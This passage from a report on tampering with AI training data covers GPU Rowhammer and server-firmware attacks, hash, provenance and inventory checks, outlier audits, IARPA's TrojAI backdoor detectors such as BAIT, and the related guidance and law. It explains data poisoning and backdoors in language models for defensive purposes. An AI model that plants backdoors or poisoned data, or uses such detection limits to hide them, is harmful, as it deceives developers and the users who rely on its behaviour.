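A year later, the GPUThor attack got past this defence. With error correction off, Lin and colleagues caused between 72,000 and 377,000 bit flips per gigabyte on four GPU models. They did this by opening the rows beside their target far more often than the decoy rows they used to confuse the memory's built-in protection.

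They then tested the A6000 with error correction on. About once an hour, they caused an error that the card could detect but not repair, which stopped every program on the card until someone reset it. Recovery in a cloud service can take up to 20 minutes. An attacker could use this to interrupt a training run repeatedly.

The team also used the bit flips to take full control of the computer, even though error correction was on. Someone with that control could change training data in memory, as malicious data-loading code can. The team did not try this, and neither study altered a training set.

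Both studies used cards with GDDR6 memory. The H100 processors that trained Olmo 3 use a different type, high-bandwidth memory, so the results do not show that the same attacks would work on them.

### Control beneath the operating system

A server's firmware runs before its operating system starts. Most servers also have a baseboard management controller (BMC), a small separate computer on the main circuit board. It lets administrators remotely restart the server, change its settings or reinstall its operating system, even when the server is switched off.

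An attacker who controls the BMC could start the server from their own operating system. Unless the disks were encrypted, the attacker could then edit any file on them, regardless of the permissions set in the server's normal operating system. Security software might not detect the edits, because it usually runs inside the normal operating system.

In June 2025 CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, confirmed that attackers were exploiting a flaw in MegaRAC, BMC firmware made by AMI. The flaw has the maximum severity score of 10 and lets someone create an administrator account over the network without a password, according to The Stack's *CVSS 10 bug in baseboard firmware exploited in the wild*.

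AMI had released a fix in March, but server makers were slow to pass it on. BeyondMachines' *CISA warns that AMI MegaRAC Vulnerability that enables server takeover is actively exploited* reports that researchers had found more than 1,000 potentially exposed servers online. Nobody has said publicly who the attackers were or what they did with the access.

AI developers use some of the affected products. Network World lists Nvidia and Supermicro among the companies that use this firmware. Hewlett Packard Enterprise had to update its Cray XD670 servers, which customers use for AI, and NetApp confirmed that the flaw affected several of its products. A training set could therefore be on vulnerable machines both in storage and during training.

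Renting a server can carry the same danger. In 2019 the security company Eclypsium showed that someone could rent a whole server, install malicious BMC firmware and return the server with the firmware still in place for the next customer. Reinstalling the operating system does not necessarily remove the firmware, because it is stored on a separate chip.

Many operators still leave these controllers open to the internet. In July 2026 researchers found more than 24,000 servers whose BMCs gave out password hashes, according to Aviatrix, a network security company. An attacker who has a hash can test guesses against it on their own computer until one matches. The weakness is in a management standard that is about 20 years old, and many of the servers still had their default passwords.

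The exploited flaw shows that attackers can get this kind of control over real servers, but none of these reports describes altered training data.

### How conventional are these risks?

The Australian Signals Directorate says that most hardware risks to AI systems "mirror those found in conventional cyber systems", but that specialised AI processors add drivers and firmware that attackers can target. It recommends accepting only signed drivers and firmware, checking software as a machine starts, and putting management controllers on a separate network.

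This is a fair description of how attackers get in. The AMI flaw works the same way whether a server holds payroll records or training data, and a separate management network would have kept most outsiders from reaching it. Disk errors also affect both kinds of data in the same way. Rowhammer began as an attack on ordinary memory, and the versions that target graphics cards fit the agency's warning about specialised processors.

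The comparison works less well for accidental faults. Signed firmware does not prevent a defective chip from calculating a file's size as zero. In a payroll system, someone will probably complain about a missing payment, but nobody is likely to notice one missing web page among billions. Training also combines the work of thousands of processors at every step, so one faulty chip can affect the whole model.

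Sensors are the clearest exception, because the agency's hardware advice does not cover interference with lidar or with microphones in public places, which most office systems do not depend on. A signature can show that a recording has not changed since the camera saved it, but not that the camera recorded what was there. To check that, a developer needs a second source, such as another type of sensor that recorded the same scene.

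## What would reveal a tampered training set, and who has to check?

A developer can reliably detect changes made after someone recorded a trustworthy copy of the data. Data that was bad from the start is much harder to find, because there is no clean version to compare it with. Tests on a finished model can find some backdoors, but most of the evidence comes from models far smaller than the leading ones. Voluntary official guidance recommends that both suppliers and developers make these checks. The main EU provisions on poisoned training data will not apply before December 2027.

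### One image record

Suppose an image dataset contains this record:

```
address:  example.com/apple.jpg
caption:  a red apple
hash:     9f2c...e041
```

The dataset's maker computed the hash from the image file when collecting the picture. Anyone who downloads the picture later can compute the hash again and compare the two hashes. With SHA-256, a widely used method, nobody knows a practical way to create a different file with the same hash.

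| What happened to the picture | Hash at download | Result of the check |
|---|---|---|
| A new owner of the domain replaced it after the maker collected it | Differs | The developer discards a bad picture |
| An attacker replaced it before the maker collected it | Matches | The developer keeps a bad picture |
| The website saved the same picture in a smaller file | Differs | The developer discards a good picture |

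The last case is very common. In CC-3M, 1.8 million of the 2.9 million pictures still online no longer matched their original hashes. At 2023 prices, an attacker with $1,000 could have bought control of about 0.08% of that dataset:

3,300,000 × 0.0008 ≈ 2,600 pictures

Even if the attacker had replaced all of them, they would have made up only about 0.15% of the pictures that failed the check. A failed check is therefore poor evidence of an attack, though it is still a good reason to discard a picture.

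The hash in this record covers only the picture. Someone who can edit the list could change the caption to "a tomato", and the picture would still match its hash. The maker can prevent this by hashing the whole list, but an attacker who can edit the list may be able to replace that hash too.

A digital signature solves this problem. The maker computes it from the list's hash with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. An attacker can compute a new hash for an altered list but cannot sign it without the secret key. *AI Data Security* (2025), from the US National Security Agency and its partners, recommends signing the original data and having each person who revises it sign the revision.

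A signature shows whose key approved the data, but the data may still be bad. If an intruder edits a vendor's files before the vendor signs them, the poisoned files will have a valid signature. The TanStack attackers similarly made the project's own release system authenticate their malicious packages.

Carlini and colleagues also assume that the dataset's maker is honest. To rely less on this assumption, they suggest a public log of every address, caption and hash, like the existing logs for website certificates. A dishonest or compromised maker who sent one customer a different list would then risk discovery. The log would not help detect a false record that everyone receives.

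### Provenance records

A provenance record describes where data came from and what people and programs did to it. The NSA and its partners recommend keeping it in a ledger that only allows additions. One way to build such a ledger is to include the previous entry's hash in each new one:

hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, entry n)

If someone alters entry 40 in a hash-chained ledger of 1,000 entries, the hashes of entries 40 to 1,000 all change. Anyone who has kept a copy of the latest hash can detect the change.

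The agencies advise recording a permanently resized or cropped picture as a new entry, with a note of the change. They also advise the developer to check the database's certificate before each training run. If the check fails, the developer should stop the run and audit the whole database.

According to *Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain* (2025), from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI, a training manifest should name each source and its exact version, and give content hashes, token counts and every processing step. The coalition also wants developers to protect the mixing proportions, for example 80% from high-confidence sources, 15% from trusted news and 5% from forums. Someone who swapped the last two numbers would triple the amount of forum text without changing any document, so every hash would still match.

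Hashes and signatures are common in software, but tools for recording a dataset's complete history are much less developed. In the 2026 edition of its supply chain guidance, the Australian Signals Directorate still describes tools for tracking every change to a dataset since its creation as "being developed".

### Bills of materials

A bill of materials is an inventory of the components in a product. After the LiteLLM attack, a company with an up-to-date inventory could have searched it for the two malicious versions instead of inspecting every machine. An inventory of datasets would let a developer identify every model trained on a dataset later found to be bad.

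In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group, which brings together security agencies from the G7 countries, published a list of recommended contents for inventories of AI systems. The list includes a hash of each model and a signature from the inventory's author. Its section on datasets covers the data's identity and provenance, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Cyber Agencies Issue New SBOMs for AI Guidance*, and the data's sensitivity, according to Morgan Lewis' *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026).

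The working group calls these "minimum elements" but says they are not mandatory. *Driving AI Transparency* (Friedman and Leiserson, 2026) argues that an optional list of 48 fields cannot serve as a minimum, and that some fields, such as "security controls", are too open-ended for different companies to fill in consistently.

In June 2026, Friedman and Leiserson described practical use of inventories for AI systems as "nascent". Two common file formats for software inventories have begun to support datasets, and several companies sell tools that create inventories for AI systems. Friedman and Leiserson also know of more than one major contractor that claims to make inventories internally. However, the industry has not agreed on what an inventory must contain, so inventories from different suppliers may be hard to compare.

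An accurate inventory can still fail to reveal tampering. If it lists a Wikipedia snapshot by name and date but gives no hash, the entry looks the same whether the developer's copy is clean or altered.

### Content credentials

Content credentials are digitally signed information attached to a photograph, video or other file. They can record the file's creator, the device or program used and any edits. A developer could use them to check that a picture came from a particular camera and hasn't been changed since.

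The NSA and its partners warn that credentials cannot establish whether the content is true. A camera may sign a picture of a staged scene just as it would any other picture.

Credentials also do little for existing web datasets. The main technical standard dates from 2022, after LAION-400M's release, and many websites remove credentials when they resize pictures. Since most pictures on the web have no credentials, an attacker can delete them from a file without making it look unusual. Credentials are more useful to a company that records data with its own cameras, because it can reject any file that lacks them. The Australian Signals Directorate lists credentials among the methods still in development.

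### Repeating the processing

A developer can also process the same raw data twice, on separate machines, and compare the hashes of the output files. The hashes should match if both runs use the same software versions, settings and random seed, and the software is designed to give repeatable results. A mismatch could come from an altered script, a tampered package on one machine or a faulty processor that skipped some files.

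This test would catch a processor like Meta's, which calculated a size of zero for files that were not empty. It would miss a false web page, because both runs start with the same page. It would also miss a malicious package that the developer had installed on both machines.

Repeating simple steps costs little. Filtering the web pages for Olmo 3 a second time by address, length, symbols and language would add about 0.4% to the estimated cost of the training run. Repeating work done by a large language model would cost more, and small numerical differences between machines can change what the model writes.

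In its October 2025 guidance, the Australian Signals Directorate recommended a related practice for models, in which developers publish a model's components and build instructions so that users can rebuild it and compare the result. Judging by Islam and Zaman's survey, few developers publish enough for outsiders to do this with training data.

### Looking for bad records

If there is no clean copy, a developer can search for unusual records. Outlier detection scores each record, for example by how improbable its text is, and flags those with extreme scores.

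Take the largest training set in Souly and colleagues' experiments, which contained 260 billion tokens. If all its documents were as long as the poisoned ones, there would be about 155 million of them. Suppose a detector flags 99% of poisoned documents and 0.1% of clean ones:

poisoned: 0.99 × 250 ≈ 248

clean: 0.001 × 155,000,000 = 155,000

Only about one in 600 flagged documents would be poisoned, so people could not realistically review every flagged document. But the developer could delete them all and lose only 0.1% of the clean data, so false alarms matter much less when the developer has data to spare.

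A 99% detection rate is plausible for random gibberish but not for poisoned text that resembles ordinary writing, such as the answers in Draganov and colleagues' Phantom Transfer.

The developer can also have people read a random sample. If a share p of the records is bad and the reviewers read n of them, the chance that the sample includes at least one bad record is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Dataset | Bad share | Records to read for a 95% chance of including one |
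|---|---|---|
| Preference data | 5% | 59 |
| Preference data | 0.5% | 598 |
| Web text with 250 poisoned documents in 155 million | 0.00016% | About 1.9 million |

Random audits are therefore practical for the small datasets that vendors deliver, but not for finding a few hundred pages in a web crawl.

The reviewers also have to recognise a bad record. A single reversed preference looks like an ordinary disagreement, so they would have to look for an unusually high rate of disagreement. Suppose reviewers normally disagree with 25% of the labels. In a sample of 100, chance typically moves that figure by about four percentage points, so a rise to 30% would not stand out. Reviewers are more likely to notice a problem if they focus on one subject or one group of annotators.

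Testing a model class by class can reveal damage that doesn't show in overall accuracy, as with the mislabelled ambulances. The test needs enough examples of each class. Dahme's test had only 39 trucks. With that many, a complete failure would be obvious, but a fall in accuracy from 90% to 85% could easily be chance.

### Official advice that later experiments contradict

The NSA and its partners suggest diluting a few poisoned examples with clean data so that the model "forgets" them. Later experiments give this advice little support for backdoors. Souly and colleagues found that 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor whether the training set was small or large, and Clarke and colleagues made some backdoors stronger by adding clean data. The advice makes more sense for poisoning that harms a model's general quality, because that harm depends on the share of bad data.

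The agencies also tell operators that a sudden change in a model's accuracy is more likely to come from an attack, and a gradual one from ordinary changes in its inputs. This could help operators spot crude attacks, but steady accuracy does not rule out a backdoor.

Another official suggestion is to train several models on different datasets and compare their answers, since a model trained on tampered data might stand out. The Australian Signals Directorate cautions in the 2026 edition that this takes more resources and may not be practical for lower-risk systems. The comparison would also work poorly against a backdoor, because the models would differ mainly on inputs containing a trigger the developer does not know.

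### What TrojAI found

A developer can also examine the finished model for signs of a backdoor. IARPA, a research agency for the US intelligence services, began work in 2020 on TrojAI, a programme to develop ways of doing this. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes the results.

In each round, research teams submitted detection programs, and the organisers ran them on a hidden collection of clean and backdoored models. The main score is the chance that a detector rates a randomly chosen backdoored model as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

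The teams settled on two main approaches. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's parameters without running the model. It is fast but becomes much less effective as models grow. Trigger inversion works backwards to find an input that sets off the hidden behaviour. It needs more computing power but was arguably more successful. The table gives the best trigger inversion score the report lists in each of six rounds.

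| Type of model | Round | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| Image classifiers | June 2020 | 0.91 |
| Classifiers of positive and negative text | March 2021 | 0.95 |
| Object detectors | August 2022 | 0.96 |
| Image classifiers | September 2022 | 0.86 |
| Detectors of malicious network traffic | February 2024 | 0.71 |
| Large language models | April 2024 | 1.00 |

One of the two methods with a perfect score on language models, called BAIT, searches for the attacker's chosen response instead of the trigger. Suppose a backdoor makes a model write "Click here for more information" followed by a harmful link. BAIT works roughly like this:

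1. It adds a possible first word, such as "Click", after each of several ordinary prompts.
2. It finds the next word that the model considers most probable on average across those prompts.
3. It adds that word and repeats the process.
4. If the probabilities stay very high whatever the prompt was, it reports a backdoor.

A backdoored model has learned one fixed sentence and, given its first word, tends to complete it even without the trigger, whereas the words a clean model produces after "Click" depend on the conversation. In a wider test on 125 language models, BAIT averaged 0.98, compared with 0.61 for five older methods that its developers had adapted.

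The backdoored models in that round all had a fixed sentence as their response, so the perfect score doesn't show that BAIT can detect other kinds of backdoor. It would probably miss one that makes a model switch to German or write random gibberish, because the words would be different each time. The models also had only about 7 billion parameters.

To qualify for the round, a backdoor had to work more than 95% of the time. The programme's evaluators later ran the four detectors with perfect scores on a small set of models with less reliable backdoors. The results varied widely, and in the worst case a detector did no better than guessing. In an earlier round with models that answer questions about a text, weaker backdoors had lowered the typical detector's score by less than 0.05. An attacker who can try a trigger many times may settle for a backdoor that works only occasionally.

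Some clean models had learned misleading shortcuts from their data, such as associating cows with grass, and the detectors sometimes wrongly flagged these shortcuts as backdoors. Detectors also tended to fit one round's models too closely, and a method that worked on images often needed substantial changes before it worked on text.

Reese and colleagues conclude that completely removing a backdoor without damaging the model is still unsolved. The programme did little work on finding poisoned records, so its detectors can warn a developer about a model without identifying the data to remove.

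### Which controls work against which kind of tampering

The ratings in the table apply if attackers cannot change the stored hashes or signing keys and the developer repeats the processing on separate machines. "Caught" means the control should normally reveal the tampering, and "partly" means it does so only in some cases. The ratings are judgements based on how each control works and on the experiments.

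| Where the data goes wrong | Hashes and signatures | Provenance records | Repeated processing | Checks on records | Tests on the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domain sold after the list was published | Caught | Missed | Missed | Partly | Partly |
| Web page already false when collected | Missed | Partly | Missed | Partly | Partly |
| Malicious package in the pipeline | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly |
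| Teacher model with a hidden trait | Missed | Partly | Missed | Partly | Partly |
| Colluding annotators | Missed | Partly | Missed | Partly | Partly |
| Vendor's files altered before delivery | Partly | Partly | Missed | Partly | Partly |
| Developer's files altered with a stolen token | Caught | Caught | Caught | Partly | Partly |
| Engineer who can approve changes | Missed | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly |
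| Interference with a sensor | Missed | Missed | Missed | Partly | Partly |
| Faulty processor that drops records | Missed | Missed | Caught | Missed | Missed |

Hashes only partly protect against malicious packages, because a lock file created during an attack can contain the hash of the malicious release. They catch changes to a vendor's files only if the vendor hashed or signed the records before the intrusion. A provenance record shows who labelled each item, which helps to find groups of annotators who always agree with one another. It can also preserve the date and version of a web page, so that a developer can check whether an editor later corrected it.

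### After a breach

A developer who learns of a breach has to find out whether anyone changed the data. The fastest way is to compare the current files with a copy made before the intruder got in. One hash for the whole dataset would show only that something had changed. A separate hash for each record would show which ones, and would take up little space. For the 3.15 billion web documents in Olmo 3's final mix, with 32 bytes for each hash:

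3,150,000,000 × 32 bytes ≈ 101 gigabytes

If the developer has no clean copy, it may be able to collect the raw data again or repeat the processing. For preference data, it could pay other annotators to relabel a sample, especially records that the vendor logged as edited during the breach.

The developer then has to trace the affected records. One altered web page might pass the filters and end up in a rewritten document, a set of questions and answers, and an 8,192-token sequence shared with other texts. The developer can find all of these if every step kept the original record's identifier. Otherwise, it may have to discard everything made from the affected source.

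If training has already finished, the developer might go back to an earlier saved version of the model and continue with clean data. This helps only if that version had not yet seen any bad records. When n bad records are scattered at random through a training run, the first one comes on average after this fraction of the run:

1 / (n + 1)

For 250 documents, that is 0.4%, so almost every saved version would already have been trained on some of the poison. A breach that affects only preference data is much easier to fix, because the developer can return to the model from before post-training.

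Retraining from the start is the most reliable option, but it is expensive. For the larger version of Olmo 3, it would mean repeating a run of almost two months. Before deciding, a developer could train two small models on the usual clean data, adding the suspicious records to only one, and compare them. The clean data is needed because some backdoors appear only in the full mix. Finding no backdoor in the small model would not rule one out in a larger model, which may be more vulnerable.

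Fine-tuning takes fewer resources, but the experiments on Pythia and on Hu and colleagues' agents suggest it works best when the developer knows which hidden behaviour to train against.

Whether to retrain the model should depend on what the intruder could do and how people use the model. If the stolen credentials only allowed reading, retraining would achieve nothing. If the intruder had write access to the finished dataset and no clean copy exists, a developer would have good reason to retrain a model that runs commands on customers' computers. For a model that only sorts holiday photographs, further testing might be enough. The developer should also check for other models trained on the affected model's output, since they may have the same fault.

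### What official guidance asks for

The May 2025 guidance came from the NSA, the FBI and CISA in the US and from security agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the UK. It divides the work between dataset publishers and the developers who train on the data. Publishers should hash the raw data, periodically download it again to look for changes, and certify that, as far as they could tell, the dataset contained no malicious material. Developers should check the hashes, sign the dataset when they receive it and consider requiring a certificate from the supplier.

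These certificates would not rule out poisoned data that nobody has found, because the agencies suggest that suppliers attest only that their products are free from *known* compromised data. The agencies admit that they cannot yet prescribe exact methods for filtering web data and call such filtering "a best-effort endeavor". They advise organisations that cannot check web-crawled data properly not to use it for now. Few small developers could follow that advice and still train a general language model.

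In its October 2025 guidance, the Australian Signals Directorate argued that preventing bad data is often more effective than detecting it. It also warned that a checksum or signature only verifies that data matches its source and cannot reveal changes made before publication.

Agencies from Canada, Japan, New Zealand, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US joined it for the 2026 edition. They added advice that developers should keep outside data on isolated systems until they have tested it, obtain bills of materials for both software and AI components, and prepare a response plan for incidents in the AI supply chain. They also advised developers to make sure suppliers report incidents as soon as they discover them. This would have helped Uber, which heard about the Fireworks breach two days after an attacker had read its drivers' details.

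The new edition also drops the claim that around 25% of organisations had suffered data poisoning and refers instead to "several organisations". This is sensible because the survey behind the figure was weak. The agencies kept the statement that joint reporting has confirmed attacks on training data. They appear to mean the May 2025 guidance, which says in general terms that malicious actors poison data but describes no specific case.

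In guidance that is not legally binding, the Coalition for Secure AI asks developers to pin every package to an exact version with a verified hash and to limit and monitor who can write to training data. It also acknowledges that it is hard to determine who is responsible when something goes wrong because so many parties handle the data.

### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act has the most direct legal requirements. Article 10 covers the data used to train high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Companies that provide these systems must manage how they collect, label and clean the data, and know where it came from. The data must be as free of errors as possible. Article 15 requires protection against attacks. Where appropriate, this includes measures to prevent, detect and respond to attempts to manipulate the training data, which the Act calls data poisoning.

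These duties do not apply yet. An amending regulation came into force on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review, and postponed them by more than a year. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, from a Spanish law firm, gives the new dates:

- **2 December 2027** for stand-alone high-risk systems, in fields such as employment, education and biometrics.
- **2 August 2028** for high-risk systems built into products that already fall under EU safety laws.

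The postponement also covers the technical documentation for these systems. Friedman and Leiserson point out that this documentation must describe the training datasets and their provenance, although the Act does not require a bill of materials.

Articles 10 and 15 apply to the company that provides the AI system, so they affect a data vendor only indirectly. Article 25 requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with suppliers of components and services that gives it the information and access it needs to comply with the Act. This requirement would probably cover a company that labels training data, but the EU has postponed this article too.

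Separate rules for general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, have applied since 2 August 2025, as the law firm CMS notes. These rules also make the model's developer responsible. Developers must document the type and origin of their training data and publish a summary of it, and those with the most powerful models must also protect them against cyberattacks. The documentation rules do not require anyone to check for poisoned records.

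US state laws take a similar approach. California's training data transparency law, AB 2013, requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of the datasets they used, including their sources or owners. Its frontier AI law, SB 53, applies to developers of the largest models. Neither law requires a data vendor to hash its files, sign them or look for tampering.

Data protection law can impose duties directly on a vendor if the records contain personal information. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, a personal data breach includes unauthorised alteration as well as theft, and a company that processes data for a customer must tell that customer about a breach without undue delay. But many training records, such as a programming exercise or a comparison between two chemistry answers, may contain no personal information. For those records, if a developer wants the vendor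 to keep a hash of each one, preserve a clean copy or report an intrusion quickly, it generally has to put those duties in the contract.
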